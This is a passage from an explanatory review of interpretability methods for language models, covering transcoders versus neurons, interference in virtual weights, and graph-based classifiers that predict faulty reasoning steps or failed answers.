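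Many of these problems arise because transcoders replace the MLPs. A graph can instead use the MLPs' own neurons. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a graph that includes all of them needs no error nodes. It also can't contain a unit that the model lacks.

A graph built from the model's own neurons would still have frozen attention patterns and nonlinear units. In Llama and Qwen models, each neuron multiplies two numbers that it reads from the residual stream, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Its activation is therefore not a sum of incoming contributions, and the attribution method needs a rule for dividing credit between the two factors. The main objection to using neurons, though, has been that they are too hard to name.

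The evidence from 2025 favoured transcoders over neurons. Ameisen and colleagues set neurons below a chosen activation to zero and compared the rest with transcoder features. Both CLTs and PLTs did substantially better in reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. Paulo and colleagues report that SAE features also score much better than neurons in automated tests of interpretability, even when only the most active neurons are counted.

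Later circuit studies made neurons look more useful. The subject–verb circuit in Llama 3.1 8B needed only a small group of them, and the most effective addition features in three open transcoders were close copies of single neurons. But GPT-5 mini was much worse at grouping neurons than at grouping transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B graphs.

#### Goodfire's claims

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went much further in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. In his view, a neuron starts with one concept and then branches to related ones. His example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

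Cammarata's evidence on language models is preliminary. thezvi's blog post *I Can See Everything* quotes his estimates for Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. For the much older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in 2023. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

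With 500 neurons, chance could change the 70% by only a few percentage points. The definition of "one main meaning" matters far more. Cammarata counts a neuron for both "iy" and "do it yourself" as having one job, but a stricter judge might count two. thezvi warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90% on the same scale.

Some OpenAI employees called the essay a historic moment. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but thought it changed little about the overall outlook, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He said the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still seemed to have more than one meaning. Hindustan Times reports that he also worried that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it.

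This matters for graphs because they depend on what a neuron does on one prompt. If a neuron has a main function and a rare second one, a label for the main function will usually be right but occasionally quite wrong.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gave more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on every pass increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. If this also holds for smaller models, a neuron graph could leave out most neurons without losing much, although predictions on some prompts can get much worse even when the average loss rises only slightly.

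They then identified each neuron's roles from the neurons that activate it and those that use its output, rather than from the topics of its example texts. Most neurons had one role, or one far more important than the others. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because it only required telling activating passages from random text, and a rough idea of the topic may be enough for that. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. It is better evidence because it measures whether the description captures how the neuron affects the rest of the model.

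These results are compatible with the 2025 comparison. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons were worse than features, while Tigges and colleagues found that neurons are good enough to describe and predict. The earlier test may also have been unfair to neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activation and below the 3rd. Setting activations below a threshold to zero would remove the negative extreme, if the 18-layer model's neurons have one.

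The implications for small models are less clear. Cammarata says that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognize, so Gemma-2-2B may have more hard-to-name neurons than a 35-billion-parameter model. Still, a neuron graph is a useful check on an important result. Two sets of transcoders may share a distortion because they were trained similarly, but a neuron graph can't contain distortions from transcoder training. If it shows the same intermediate step, that step is much less likely to be an artifact of the transcoders.

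### How often a graph gives a satisfying account

The best-known success rate comes from Anthropic's companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the team estimated that they found satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how often the method works on ordinary text. A satisfying account may also be incomplete or unfaithful to the model. Ameisen and colleagues describe even their successful circuits as partial, because the circuits leave out most of the features and the contents of the error nodes.

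Figures for small models measure narrower things and depend heavily on the task. In the automatically annotated graphs described earlier, the expected intermediate step nearly always appeared for questions about capitals, but for addition problems, hardly any groups described a step in the calculation. These results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure of a quarter, because finding an expected group is easier than explaining a prediction.

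Anyone who plans to rely on graphs for a particular kind of prompt can get a more relevant success rate by testing, say, 20 such prompts chosen at random. They would decide beforehand what an adequate explanation must include, then count the graphs that meet this standard and are confirmed by an intervention. This rate would probably be lower than the share of graphs that look convincing.

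## From one prompt to a general claim

A well-tested graph shows, at best, how a model made one prediction, because everything it holds fixed comes from a single run. Even a perfect graph for the Dallas prompt would only show that Gemma-2-2B used Texas as an intermediate step on that prompt. An analyst needs evidence from many such questions to claim that the model finds capitals by first working out the state.

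### Trying the mechanism on other prompts

A general claim should specify which prompts it covers, such as questions about the capital of the US state that contains a named city. The analyst can then write down in advance what the claim predicts for new prompts:

| Prompt | What it tests | Prediction if the model works out the state first |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas is in a state whose capital is" | Different wording | Texas features are active and "Austin" is likely |
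| "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" | Different state | California features replace the Texas ones |
| "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is" | Different question | Texas features stay and "say a capital" features weaken |
| "The capital of the country containing Dallas is" | Step shouldn't matter | Suppressing Texas features hardly affects "Washington" |

If suppressing the Texas features also makes the model get the country wrong, those features probably do something more general than supply the state. Obscure towns are another useful check, because the mechanism should fail when the model can't identify a town's state. If the model still gives the right capital with no state feature active, either it computes the answer another way or the transcoder lacks a feature for that state.

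The test prompts should include some that were not used to choose or label the features. In a test like this, the verb features from the MIT licence example proved specific to verb lists but were absent from many of them.

If a mechanism appears on all of 20 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that it appears on at least 86% of the prompts the claim covers. If it appears on a single random prompt, we can be 95% confident only that it appears on at least 5% of them, and analysts seldom choose their first prompt at random.

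Two graphs can look different even when the model does much the same thing on both prompts, because pruning and feature splitting change which nodes remain. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests the common assumption that structural differences between circuits are evidence of distinct mechanisms. It is safer to make the same intervention on both prompts and compare the effects.

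By these standards, the state step in Gemma-2-2B is fairly well supported, because Patel and colleagues tested it on dozens of places, and so did Birardi and Paulo. Most published graphs have no comparable evidence.

### Connections that don't depend on the prompt

Instead of collecting graphs, one could try to read the connections between features directly from the weights. Part of every edge is the same on all prompts. If feature $s$ writes to the residual stream and feature $t$ reads from it later at the same position, the virtual weight between them is

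$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\Big)^{\top} W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Ignoring normalization, the virtual weight $V_{s \to t}$ times the activation of $s$ gives the part of the edge that stays in the residual stream. The part that passes through attention heads also depends on the attention patterns, so the virtual weight doesn't include it.

The main problem is interference. There are far more features than dimensions in the residual stream, so almost every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight. Suppose the 524,000 features of Llama-3.2-1B's CLT read and wrote random unit vectors in its 2,048-dimensional residual stream. A feature's virtual weights would typically be around 0.02, but the largest would be about 0.1 by chance. Some of these accidental weights link features that are never active together, so they never affect the model's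 output.

Ameisen and colleagues saw this in their 18-layer model. Many of the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature led to features with no clear connection to games. One solution is to study only the features active in a narrow domain, which worked well for addition. Another is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. They call their preferred version target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

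$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{s \to t}$$

The averages are over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of $s$, with more weight on tokens where $t$ is strongly active. If the two features are never active together, the fraction is zero, so the connection disappears. With this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

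TWERA removes accidental connections, but it can also produce a ranking that mostly reflects which features occur together. Suppose $s$ has an activation of 4 whenever one target is active, and a virtual weight of 0.2 to that target. Its TWERA is 0.8. If $s$ is active for only 1% of a second target's activation, again at 4, a virtual weight of 2 gives a TWERA of 0.08. The first connection therefore has ten times the TWERA of the second, with a tenth of the virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values.

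Suppression is a bigger problem for TWERA. If "known name" features always switch off the "can't answer" feature, the two are never active together, so TWERA removes the connection, even though that connection explains why the model answers.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to understanding a model's circuits across all prompts. They say avoiding it was their primary reason for studying graphs of single prompts. They trained two copies of a toy network that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions, starting each copy from a different random point. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones wouldn't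 separate them. They describe all of this as very preliminary.

### Measuring interference in a trained model

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson found interference weights in a real, though tiny, language model (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization, then replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, including those that pass through attention. This gave about 331 million weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

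They then measured two properties of these weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $p_j$ is the token's probability. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its source is rarely active or if the model is already nearly certain about the token. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction loss when the researchers remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value.

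For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any logit favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights, because other parts of the model outweigh it. When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness rather than size, "E" rose to second, behind "T".

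Sorting weights by size sometimes works. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to characters that made sense. A feature for line breaks was harder to interpret because input arriving through attention almost cancelled its largest positive weights, which came from token positions. Its most important weights were negative ones from other kinds of white space, which keep the feature off. TWERA would probably have missed these negative weights.

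Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 and still left about 50 million weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average, although many of these effects were tiny. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights could account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

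Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would help much, and think progress depends on finding better units than these tokens and features. The exact percentages may not hold for other models, since training stopped while the loss was still falling. Both measures also take too much compute to calculate for every weight in a large model.

Graphs of single prompts avoid the worst of this problem because both ends of an edge must be active. Two active features can still be connected by accident. That edge is real on that prompt, but it is a poor basis for a general claim unless it also helps on other prompts.

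### Predicting wrong reasoning steps

Another way to go beyond a single prompt is to compute thousands of graphs and look for statistical differences. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues did this for the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). They trained per-layer transcoders for the model and used circuit-tracer to make a graph at the end of each reasoning step. They pruned each graph and calculated statistics such as the number of nodes, the strength of activations and the density of connections. They then used a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong.

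The table gives the probability, as a percentage, that a method ranks a random wrong step above a random correct one, so guessing would score 50. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems. The best baselines all used only the model's output scores.

| Task | Steps that were wrong | Best baseline | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 0.2% | 58.8 | 75.9 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.5 | 92.5 |
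| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.6 | 70.2 |

The arithmetic score is impressive, but wrong steps are so rare that the classifier would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would also flag 37% of the correct ones. Of 10,000 steps, it would flag about 3,780, of which 114 would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues also say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker.

The classifier also learned patterns specific to each task. It scored 57.0 on GSM8K when trained on arithmetic, below the best baseline, and 45.8 on logic when trained on GSM8K, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the specialized ones on arithmetic and GSM8K, but the results showed no sign of a general pattern for faulty reasoning.

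The labels are another weakness, at least for GSM8K, where a larger language model judged the steps. In a check on logic and arithmetic steps, this judge agreed with people 84% of the time, and people agreed with each other 87% of the time.

### Patterns in failed answers

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* applies the same idea to models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It combines feature-level attributions from Llama-3 8B Instruct into graphs whose nodes are token positions at each layer. On three sets of questions, the graphs for correct answers tended to have longer paths and denser connections, while those for wrong answers depended more on a few central nodes. A classifier trained on these graphs was on average 11.53% more accurate than the model itself when asked whether its answer was right. The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart. Half of the test answers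 were correct, so guessing would score 50%.

This baseline is easy to beat. It counts an answer as correct whenever the model prefers "Yes" to "No", so a model that tends to say yes will do badly even if its confidence is informative. The paper doesn't compare the classifier with any other method. Length could also explain part of the difference, because a graph's density depends on how many nodes it has.

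The paper's account of small patterns within the graphs is also inconsistent. It defines a "branch" as two nodes pointing to the same third node, which would mean information converges. But it interprets the larger number of branches in correct answers as information spreading to several nodes.

A community tool called circuit-motifs uses a method from systems biology to search for such recurring patterns in Neuronpedia graphs. Lin and colleagues announced it in April 2026 without reporting any results. A pattern is interesting only if it is more common than in random graphs with similar layers and numbers of connections. In a graph where edges only run forward, for example, a triangle in which A feeds B and both feed C will often occur by chance.

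### Does a good prediction mean a true explanation?

A classifier can succeed even if the graphs misrepresent how the model works. It only needs the graphs of right and wrong answers to differ consistently, and the transcoders' distortions could produce such a difference. Zhao and colleagues use the influence of error nodes as one of their statistics. If a wrong step contains unusual text that the transcoders reproduce badly, the classifier could detect the mistake from how much the graph leaves unexplained.

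Their own tests give little evidence that the connections matter most. Removing the statistics on connections and paths lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing those on activations and influence lowered it to 88.3. A comparison with transcoder activations alone would show how much the graph adds.

The main graphs also explain the token *after* a finished step, when any mistake is already in the text, so they may show how the model responds to a mistake rather than why it made one. Graphs made before the step still scored 85.9 on arithmetic, which is better evidence that something detectable comes before the error.

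Zhao and colleagues also changed features to correct two mistakes. In one, the model multiplied too early in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). Setting a multiplication feature in the last layer to zero made the model add first and reach the right answer, which shows that the feature affected the choice of operation. But a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the next word, so the result is weak evidence about the longer paths in the graph. Two successes are also too few to establish how often such corrections work.

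The study of retrieved documents tested its explanation on more cases. Its graphs suggested that the model attended too little to the question, so the researchers strengthened attention to the question and weakened early attention to the documents. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a gain of about 34 correct answers. This supports the general diagnosis, but changing attention might help for other reasons.

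### From small models to larger ones

A mechanism found in a model with 1 to 4 billion parameters is a reasonable hypothesis about a larger one, especially for simple tasks. The Dallas question is the best example, since Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku all have a Texas step and a "say a capital" step. There may also be broader similarities. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest part of a model that approximates its full output. In a variety of models, a small set of nodes, mostly in early layers, was enough to reproduce the most likely next tokens. But models that share this pattern can still use different features and steps.

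Findings about planning, however, don't always hold across models. Someone who studied "a" and "an" only in the two smallest Qwen3 models would have concluded that language models don't plan even one word ahead. Even models of similar size can differ, as Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B do on rhymes.

A positive result in a small model therefore carries over to larger models better than a negative one. If a small model solves a task in a certain way, we know that training can produce that mechanism, though a larger model may have added shortcuts or replaced it. We can infer very little from a mechanism's absence in a small model about a model that is better at the task.

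The best test is to repeat the same experiment across several sizes in one model family, such as Qwen3, then in another, such as Gemma 3. If the step appears at every size and interventions on it have similar effects, it is more likely to exist in the next larger model. If its effect weakens steadily as the models grow, the small model is a poor guide to larger ones. However, transcoders often reproduce larger models less well, so researchers should check a step that disappears from the graph with an intervention or a neuron graph before concluding that the model has stopped using it.
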